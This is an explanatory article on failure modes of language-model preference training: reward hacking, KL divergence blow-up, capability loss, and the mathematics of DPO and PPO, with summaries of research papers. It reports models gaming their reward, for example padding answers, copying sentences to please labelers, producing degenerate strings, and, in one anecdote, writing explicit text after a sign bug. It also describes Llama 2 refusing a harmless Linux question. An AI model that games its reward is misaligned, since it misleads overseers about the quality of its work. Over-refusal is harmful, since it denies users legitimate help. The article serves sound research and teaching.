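# Reward hacking, KL divergence blow-up and capability loss in preference optimisation (DPO, GRPO and related methods)

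## What preference training is, and three ways it goes wrong

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. The model gets most of its knowledge earlier, first from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then usually from imitating example answers. Developers also want its answers to be helpful, accurate, polite and safe. Nobody has managed to write those qualities down as a formula, but people can compare two answers and say which they prefer. In preference training, developers collect many such comparisons and train the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

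Preference training can go wrong in three ways that are common enough to have been widely studied. Most methods turn the comparisons into a score, and the model may learn to exploit faults in that score. The model may also drift far from the one it started as, or lose abilities it had before. Understanding these problems requires a few terms and one equation.

### From comparisons to a score

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model under training, viewed as this distribution, is called the *policy*. The *reference model* is a frozen copy, usually of the policy from the start of preference training. Its probabilities don't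 change, so researchers can measure how far the policy has drifted from them.

A *preference pair* is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. In the classic recipe, the starting model writes both answers and a person marks them, though another language model can do the marking. Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The reward model is usually a language model with one small added layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a score (described in Lambert's 2026 textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

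People supply choices, not scores, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))]

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. In practice, the software minimises the average of −log P over the pairs.

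The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy under the objective below. A reward of 7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

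A more serious weakness is that the reward model learns whatever separates preferred answers from rejected ones in the data, whether or not it is wanted. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a labeler may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is wrong. The reward model also has to extrapolate when it scores answers unlike any in its training pairs. For these reasons, the score that training maximises is called the *proxy reward*, as distinct from the *true reward*, which is the quality the score is supposed to represent.

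### The objective and its optimum

If training only maximised the proxy reward, it would push the policy towards the highest-scoring outputs, including those scored highly by mistake. The usual defence is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this penalty keeps the policy near the region where the reward model had its training data and where the language is known to be reasonable. Rafailov and colleagues add that it helps to preserve variety, so that the policy does not settle on a single high-scoring answer.

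The charge is a multiple of the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a policy π and a reference model π_ref,

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt. Put in words: draw answers from the policy, work out how many times more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference model, take the natural logarithm, and average. The unit is the nat. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Nobody can sum over every possible answer of a real model, so, as *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes, training code estimates the divergence from samples.

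The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence matters. The average is taken over the policy's own answers, so the divergence rises sharply when the policy gives answers that the reference model almost never gave, and rather little when it stops giving answers that the reference model often gave. Suppose the reference model gives some answer 39% of the time and the policy never gives it, sharing its probability among the rest in proportion. The divergence is then 0.49 nats. Raising a different answer from 1% to 98% instead gives a divergence of about 4.4 nats.

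The full objective is then

J(π) = average proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

in which β sets the price of drift, in units of reward per nat. This is the KL-regularised objective, and it has an exact solution. The derivation, which follows an appendix by Rafailov and colleagues, takes three steps. Begin by writing both terms as one average over answers drawn from the policy:

J(π) = average of { r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] }

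Next, define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β) and dividing by whatever total Z makes the results sum to 1:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  with Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β · log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z. Finally, put this in place of r(y) in the first line. The reference probabilities cancel, and what is left is

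J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

Z does not depend on the policy, so training can change only the last term. Its minimum is zero, reached when the policy equals π_opt, so π_opt is the best possible policy. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the same result without calculus, using one identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative. Dymetman traces the formula to work in control theory from 2005 and 2007 and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats it as generalised Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward in place of evidence. This shows the danger of a mistaken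 reward, which enters the update with the same weight as a correct one.

### A worked example with three answers

Take a prompt with only three possible answers. The plain answer is dull but harmless; the reference model gives it probability 0.60, and its proxy reward is 0. The good answer has probability 0.39 and proxy reward 1. The last answer is a hack, some string of text that is worthless to the user but happens to set off the reward model. Its probability is only 0.01, and its proxy reward is 5. For the true reward, let the good answer be worth 1 and the other two nothing. The formula then gives these optimal policies:

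| Policy | Plain answer | Good answer | Hack | KL to reference (nats) | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Optimum at β = 5 | 54% | 43% | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 19% | 34% | 47% | 1.55 | 2.70 | 0.34 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 98% | 4.46 | 4.94 | 0.01 |

As β falls, the proxy reward rises with each row of the table, while the true reward improves slightly and then collapses. The change is abrupt because β is inside an exponential. Training multiplies the hack's probability relative to the plain answer by exp(5/β). Halving β squares this factor, which is 2.7 at β = 5, 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5.

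The best setting for the user is β ≈ 1.85, where the average true reward reaches 0.47. Even at this setting, the hack has a probability of about 11%, because the training that makes the good answer more likely also makes the hack more likely. A developer who can see only the proxy column cannot find this setting.

Even a hack that is very rare under the reference model can become the most likely answer if β is low enough. Suppose the reference model gave the hack a probability of one in a million, with the plain answer's probability raised to make up the difference. The trained model would then produce the hack less than 1% of the time at β = 0.5, but 96% of the time at β = 0.25.

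The formula also doesn't distinguish a hack from a good answer. If the hack were instead a correct proof that the starting model finds once in a hundred attempts, the bottom row would describe a success, with the same KL divergence of 4.46 nats. A KL penalty therefore holds back rare excellent answers as well as rare hacks.

All of this describes where a perfect optimiser would end up. Real training samples only some answers, takes small steps and often stops well short of the optimum. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* also notes that the practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective. A run at β = 0.5 is pulled towards 98% hacks but may not reach that level.

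### PPO, DPO and GRPO

Classic RLHF uses PPO (proximal policy optimisation). The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the scores. The update then makes tokens more probable where the result was better than a second network, the value function, predicted. A clipping rule limits how much any one batch of answers can change the policy.

DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a policy without a separate reward model. The formula for π_opt gives the best policy for a given reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the policy's probabilities, which can then be trained directly on preference pairs. The standard version uses a fixed set of pairs and needs no new answers during training.

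GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), from DeepSeek, keeps the sampling but drops the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's *advantage* is its score relative to the group's average.

GRPO accepts any score as its reward. The score can come from a reward model or be a *verifiable reward*, such as 1 if a sum is right or a program passes its tests and 0 if not. The objective is the same in both cases. Much of the published evidence on GRPO comes from mathematics and programming with verifiable rewards. This evidence is useful for understanding the optimiser, for example how quickly it drifts and when it becomes unstable, but less useful for understanding the faults of preference data, because those runs use no preference data.

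### Three failures, each possible alone

*Reward hacking* is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's faults. Lambert's examples include wordy, confident but unhelpful answers, and the repetition of rare tokens that raise the score. *Overoptimisation* is the corresponding pattern in the training curves, where the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimised model does improve on new prompts, but at a proxy task that differs from the intended one.

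A policy can hack its reward without drifting far from the reference model. Suppose that 39% of the reference model's answers already contain padding and that the reward model scores padding highly. A policy that pads 98% of its answers can be as little as 0.83 nats from the reference model, whereas raising a behaviour from 1% of answers to 98% takes at least 4.4 nats. KL divergence measures how unusual the new behaviour is by the reference model's standards, so a bad habit that was already common can become almost universal with little increase in KL.

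*KL blow-up* is a rapid, uncontrolled rise in a measured KL divergence during training. It can happen even when the reward is flawless, because the code for the KL penalty, which is meant to restrain the policy, may be faulty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, examined a popular way of implementing the penalty, which is to estimate the divergence from samples and then differentiate the estimate. They found that this does not enforce the penalty as intended, and that the mistake may affect several widely used open-source projects.

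*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a drift failure with this kind of origin. It studies diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. With one common estimator, the measured KL fell sharply below zero, which is impossible for a true divergence, while the updates grew out of control and the policy drifted freely. A different estimator kept the measured KL and the updates steady throughout. Diffusion models are unusual enough that the result may not apply to ordinary language models. Still, an alarm set only for a rising KL would have missed this failure.

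*Capability loss* means that the policy does worse at something the starting model did well. When the loss appears on general ability tests after preference or safety training, it is called *alignment tax*. Capability loss can occur even when the score is faithful and the KL divergence is small, because developers usually measure the score and the average KL divergence only on prompts in the training set. If translation makes up one prompt in two hundred, and the policy moves by 4 nats on translation and not at all elsewhere, the average is 0.02 nats. If the training set contains no translation, damage there doesn't affect the average.

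Some cases are harder to sort. In 2023 Meta's Llama 2 chat model became known for refusing innocent requests. In Lambert's example, a user asked how to kill a Linux process, a routine computer operation, and the model declined to harm processes "or any other living being". The refusal plainly failed the user, but it is not clear that the policy exploited a fault in a score. Lambert attributes such refusals more to the guidelines behind the data and to deployment settings, such as the model's standing instructions, than to the training method. If the guidelines called for that much caution, the policy did what its trainers meant to reward.

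### Three KL divergences that share a name

Researchers who write that "the KL exploded" may have any of three quantities in mind.

The KL divergence in the objective compares the policy with the reference model, so it measures how far the policy has drifted over the whole training run. It is the only KL divergence that β acts on directly.

Another measure compares the policy with its own recent version. PPO and GRPO write a batch of answers and may then take several update steps on it, each of which can move the policy further from the version that wrote the answers. Both algorithms track the ratio of new to old probability for each token. The ratio starts at 1, and clipping removes the incentive to push it further once it leaves a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. Because the comparison restarts with each batch, the policy can drift far from the reference model through many small changes, even if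 this measure stays low. According to Lambert, many language-model runs take only one step per batch, in which case clipping has no effect. But the Tülu 3 team, which trained an openly documented set of models, took four passes per batch for the versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and reduced this to one at 405 billion to keep training stable.

The remaining divergence has nothing to do with learning. Large training systems use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute updates. *QaRL* (2026) describes how the two can give different probabilities for the same text even when they load identical weights. Lambert lists the causes, which include differences in numerical precision and in how each program splits the work across processors. So the answers come from a slightly different policy than the one under training, before a single update has taken place. The gap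 per token is small, but it adds up. An average of 0.001 nats per token comes to 10 nats over an answer of 10,000 tokens, a length that models trained for step-by-step reasoning do reach. (The same arithmetic is a reason to check whether a published KL figure is per token or per answer.)

Raising β does not narrow this gap. The usual correction multiplies each token's contribution to the update by the ratio of the two programs' probabilities, often with a cap; Lambert mentions a cap of 2. *QaRL* treats this ratio as separate from the one that PPO clips. Some systems combine the two by taking the "old" probabilities straight from the generating program. Lambert explains that the clipping then works on a noisier ratio that already differs from 1 before the first step.

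## 2017 to 2022: the KL penalty is adopted and overoptimisation is measured

The KL penalty is older than preference training. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from a prior policy. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016; presented at ICML 2017) applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences.

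Jaques and colleagues first trained a network to write melodies by predicting the next note in 30,000 songs, but 63% of its notes fell in excessively repeated stretches. They then trained it further with a reward based on rules of melody, which they knew covered only part of what makes a tune pleasant, and a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. The repetition almost disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison network trained on the rules alone, without the penalty, diverged so far that the frozen copy gave its notes an average probability of about 0.026, roughly what random notes would get.

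Their other network wrote molecules as strings of letters, and here they ran into reward hacking. The network could get reward by repeating the letter N or writing a long chain of carbon atoms, so they added penalties against both. Even then, the molecules became simpler and richer in carbon, and one measure of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42. Jaques and colleagues attribute this partly to carbon already being very common in the original network's output. A KL penalty does little to discourage output that the original network was already likely to produce.

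### The penalty enters preference training

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to language models trained on human choices. The OpenAI team took the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a reward model on their choices, and ran PPO with the KL penalty subtracted from the reward.

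The penalty kept the outputs varied and kept the policy in the range where the reward model's scores were still valid. In the story-continuation tasks, it also helped define the task, because the labelers judged only style and the penalty was needed to keep the text coherent and on topic.

When the team removed the KL penalty, the policy wrote strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". An accident showed that the penalty can keep text fluent but can't correct a wrong reward. A coding error flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so that training still held the model close to natural language. Because labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write only that, in fluent prose, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem after the run had finished.

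Choosing β was difficult from the start because runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target KL and adjusted β during training. β rises, by at most 2% per step, when the measured KL is above the target, and falls when it is below. The targets were 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 nats for cheerful text.

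The KL penalty did not stop Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation models from exploiting the labelers. With 60,000 labels, the trained model copied whole sentences in 71% of cases on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labelers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time, respectively. The researchers suspected that some labelers were checking mainly for copying, which is a quick way to make sure a summary is accurate. The starting model already copied sometimes, opening 10% of its news summaries with the article's first three words. Training raised this to 78%, a change that can add as little as 1.25 nats of KL divergence.

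A year later Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used larger models and supervised their labelers much more closely. They kept the penalty to preserve variety and to keep the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time.

They also tested what happens when the penalty is too weak. Using an earlier version of their reward model, they trained policies with different values of β and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with the human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labelers' preferences fell increasingly below the reward model's predictions and eventually became anti-correlated with them. The policies reached KL divergences of up to about 250.

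The KL penalty was a standard part of the training method by 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* introduced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The paper's stated purpose for the penalty was to mitigate overoptimisation of the reward model.

### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argued that the KL penalty would be necessary even if the reward were perfect. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, but a language model should be able to produce varied text. Better exploration or a better reward wouldn't fix this, because the objective doesn't reward variety.

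With the KL penalty, the optimal policy has a closed form, which Korbak and colleagues interpret as a Bayesian posterior with the reference model as the prior. Training then amounts to variational inference, which adjusts a tractable distribution until it is as close as possible to a posterior. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a strong penalty makes the update modest, while a weak one amounts to taking the reward as close to absolute truth.

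This reading is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. A developer can define the wrong posterior, because the reward is faulty or β is badly chosen, or can define the right one and fail to reach it. Ziegler and colleagues had already seen some of the second kind. In a test where they could estimate the optimal policy, PPO was well short of it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

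Korbak and colleagues also suggested that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They pointed to Generative Distributional Control, a method that minimises a different divergence, isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, and gets comparable results. They acknowledged that their account gave little help in choosing β and didn't explain why reward in practice grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as Bai and colleagues had found in the same year. It also took the reward as given, so it didn't address how quickly a faulty reward does damage.

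### Measuring the damage

Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes many human judgements, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a model in place of human judges. They treated the score from the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. This gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, in most runs one with 1.2 billion parameters, and measured the gold score of its answers. They scaled the gold score so that the starting policy averages 0 and a gain of 1 is one standard deviation.

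They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty switched off in all but one set of experiments. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training: the policy writes n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score. Stiennon and colleagues had given a formula for how far this moves the output from the starting policy:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The best of 10 answers is 1.4 nats away, the best of 1,000 is 5.9, and the best of 60,000 is 10.0.

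In both cases the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d = √KL, the gold scores followed two simple laws:

Best-of-n: gold gain = d · (α − β · d)

PPO: gold gain = d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are constants that Gao and colleagues fitted to the curves. This β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient β, which was zero in most of these runs. Roughly, α describes the curve's initial climb and β describes how strongly it bends back down. The PPO law can't be exactly right near the start, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They tested the best-of-n law more strictly, choosing it using data up to n = 1,000 and then finding that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

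Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For PPO the slope is α − β log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). At that point the bracketed term in the PPO law equals β, so the gain is β · d.

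The constants in this example are invented. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. This is a KL of 6.25 nats, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from only 12 already gives a gain of about 0.94. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gain from PPO peaks at about 0.90 when d = exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5, a KL of about 20 nats.

Scaling each curve to its own peak removes the constants. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the gain as a fraction of its peak is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for PPO.

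| KL, relative to the KL at the peak | Best-of-n: share of peak gain | PPO: share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| 4 times | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 times | −195% | 0% |

If the laws hold, stopping too early loses little of the possible gain. A PPO run that stops at a quarter of the ideal KL gives up 15% of it, while one that runs to 7.4 times the ideal KL loses all of it.

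Larger proxies did better, and their constants changed smoothly with size. For PPO, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy, with β shrinking as the proxy grew. The peak depends on the exponential of α/β, so a small change in β moves it a long way, and a KL limit that suits one reward model may be badly wrong for another. In the example above, reducing β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the gain there from 0.90 to 1.55.

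More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many distinct comparisons made a difference, but training on the same comparisons four times did not. Policy size had a surprisingly small effect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score and gained less than the smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same KL.

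Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mostly to answers moving outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn that more length is always good, and optimisation will then lengthen answers past the point where that is true. If the proxy were instead the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting on it would partly select for noise, and the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but would not fall.

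A large caveat is that the gold reward is a model's score, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and gold scores but not the gap between the gold score and what people want. The evidence that real people's preferences rise and fall in the same way comes from Stiennon and colleagues, whose curve is much coarser.

### The penalty as early stopping

In one set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, a run with a penalty had a higher proxy score than a run without one, but the same gold score. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL, which is an earlier point on the same curve of gold score against KL, so its effect on the gold score was equivalent to stopping early.

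This result is consistent with the theory. The closed-form optimum has the highest *proxy* reward possible at its KL divergence, so a penalised run should get more proxy reward per nat, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that the extra proxy reward is worth anything. In these runs it was worth nothing, and the penalty only widened the gap between the score that a developer sees and the score that matters. Gao and colleagues left the penalty off in all their other PPO experiments for this reason. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts as a general rule of thumb that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL.

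Gao and colleagues warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run, and said they had seen some evidence of this. They mostly used default settings for PPO, which limits the size of each update and so indirectly slows the drift from the starting policy. They didn't know why this indirect limit seemed to lead to less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can be no better than a stopping rule in one well-tuned setup with one kind of reward, but it doesn't establish that this is always so.

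The same experiments show that KL is a poor measure for comparing methods. PPO's KL was far higher than best-of-n's for the same improvement, as Stiennon and colleagues had also noticed. Some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although PPO reached a higher peak.

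Their formula also suggests that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model along the way would help. If the policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the predicted gain increases by β · d · log k. In the PPO example, four stages would add about 1.2 to a gain of 0.9. The calculation assumes that α and β stay constant across stages and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail if the stages become too short.

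### How much drift the data can support

Although Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons, they found no clean law for its effect. A developer with ten thousand comparisons therefore couldn't say how much larger the KL budget should be with a million. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, offer an answer. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the attainable gain in gold reward grows as

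√min(log M, K)

Whichever is smaller, the budget or the logarithm of the data, sets the limit.

Their theory starts from a very simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, and each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of them relevant. The policy knows the outcomes of M comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come up, and has to pick a relevant response. They prove that no policy can gain more than

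σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof consists of two separate bounds, the first of which concerns the KL budget, K. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gains zero on average. A standard inequality relates the average of a quantity under one distribution to the KL divergence from another. For normally distributed rewards, it limits the gain to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This limit is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K), which matches the square-root growth found in earlier experiments.

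The other bound concerns the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons provide no information about other responses, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At best, the policy finds the best of about 2pM random draws. The bound contains a logarithm because the expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as σ√(2 log N).

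Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this upper bound. Comparing every pair within a set of about √(2M) responses gives a complete ranking of that set. The policy can then choose the highest-ranked response from a random subset whose size fits the KL budget. When the budget and the data are both large, this comes within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound. Noisy comparisons change the constants but not the form of the law.

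In the experiments, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 sampled responses to each. For each proxy, they found the n at which best-of-n reached its highest gold score and examined how that peak grew with M. For the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) was 0.992 for a curve in √log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Reweighting the sampled responses by the exponential of their proxy score, to imitate the KL-regularised optimum, gave almost the same results.

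The evidence for the exact form is weaker than these figures suggest. For the smallest proxy, log M fits about as well as √log M, at 0.990, and the statistical tests can't distinguish the two. The tests favour √log M for the larger proxies when the labels are noiseless. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, the fits drop to between 0.947 and 0.963. The data clearly rule out growth as fast as M or √M.

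In practice, the KL budget should grow as log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one lets the policy start optimising the proxy's errors. A hundred times as much data adds only 4.6 nats to the budget, which raises the attainable gain by 41% if pM was 100 and by 22% if it was 10,000. Because p is a stylised quantity that can't be measured from a real dataset, the rule is useful for adjusting a budget that already works but not for setting the first one. Aouad and colleagues also selected among sampled responses rather than training a policy. Since PPO uses up KL much faster than best-of-n does, their budgets in nats shouldn't be applied to PPO.

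### When a small KL divergence is no protection

Both of these scaling laws suggest that a policy close enough to the reference model is fairly safe. The normal distribution in Aouad and colleagues' theory guarantees this, because extreme rewards are so rare that reaching them requires a large KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined what happens without that guarantee. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

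They write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and their result depends on how common very large errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for every a > 0. Their theorem states that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average, then for any proxy reward target and any KL limit above zero, some policy beats the target while staying within the limit. If the true reward is light-tailed, so that the errors alone make the proxy heavy-tailed, such a policy's gain in true reward approaches zero as its KL does.

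The trick is to hack very rarely and very hard. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of answers with a proxy reward above t to c/t, where c is the gain wanted. Leave the relative probabilities of all other answers alone. The average proxy reward goes up by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of the answers now scores more than t. The KL cost is at most about

(c/t) · log(1 / P(reward > t))

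With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence goes to zero as t increases. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
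| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row the proxy reward rises by at least 10. In the bottom row only one answer in 100,000 is a hack and the rest are what the reference model would have written, so the average true reward hardly changes. With the light tail, raising the threshold does not reduce the KL divergence, which stays at about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues prove that when the tails are light, a limit on KL also limits how much proxy reward a policy can gain, and the maximum gain shrinks to zero as the KL does. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, they show that weakening the penalty makes the true reward of the best policy grow without limit.

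To see whether real reward models produce light-tailed or heavy-tailed scores, the researchers tested two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores mostly looked close to a normal distribution, which has light tails, but the evidence was ambiguous for the larger model on random tokens. They then searched directly for token strings with extreme scores. The best string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text. It was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. However, the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out strings that are easier to exploit.

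The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, not that training would find one, and a hack that appears once in 100,000 answers is hard to discover by sampling. A bounded reward, such as a score that can only be 0 or 1, rules out this form of the problem, but some goals have naturally heavy-tailed rewards. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system rewarded by its profit, where capping the reward would teach it to ignore huge losses. They also think that adjusting β to hold the KL at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would be especially risky with heavy-tailed errors. With the KL fixed, more proxy reward would have to come from more severe hacks, which would lower the quality of ordinary answers.

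Overoptimisation shouldn't occur if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, yet Gao and colleagues measured it repeatedly. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors are not independent, because features that give an answer an undeserved high score also tend to make it worse. They can't exclude the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the two models they tested. Under either explanation, they argue, the KL term alone can't explain why preference training has worked as well as it has.

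## 2023 to 2024: DPO drops the reward model but still overoptimises

Gao and colleagues measured overoptimisation against a separate reward model, which the policy learned to exploit. DPO has no separate reward model, but its answers also improve for a while and then get worse as the policy drifts, often within the first pass through the training data. The loss function explains much of this, because it contains β but never measures the KL divergence that β is supposed to limit.

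### From the best policy to a loss

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under the KL-regularised objective, rearranged to give the reward:

r(y) = β · log[π_opt(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z

Rafailov and colleagues used this to make the policy do the job of a reward model. The obstacle is the normalising total Z, a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so β · log Z is the same for each and cancels:

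r(A) − r(B) = β · log[π_opt(A) / π_ref(A)] − β · log[π_opt(B) / π_ref(B)]

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can compute. The last step is to replace π_opt, which is unknown, with the policy under training, and to adjust that policy until it predicts the labelers' choices as well as possible:

margin = β · log[π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)] − β · log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

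loss = −log[1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with β · log[π(y) / π_ref(y)] in place of the score. That quantity is the *implicit reward*, and the *margin* is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, some policy's implicit reward can express any preferences that a reward function could express through the Bradley–Terry model. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based training at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

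Each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The update is scaled by β times the probability that the policy, treated as a reward model, assigns to the rejected answer being better. That probability falls as the margin between the two answers grows, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly have less influence. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

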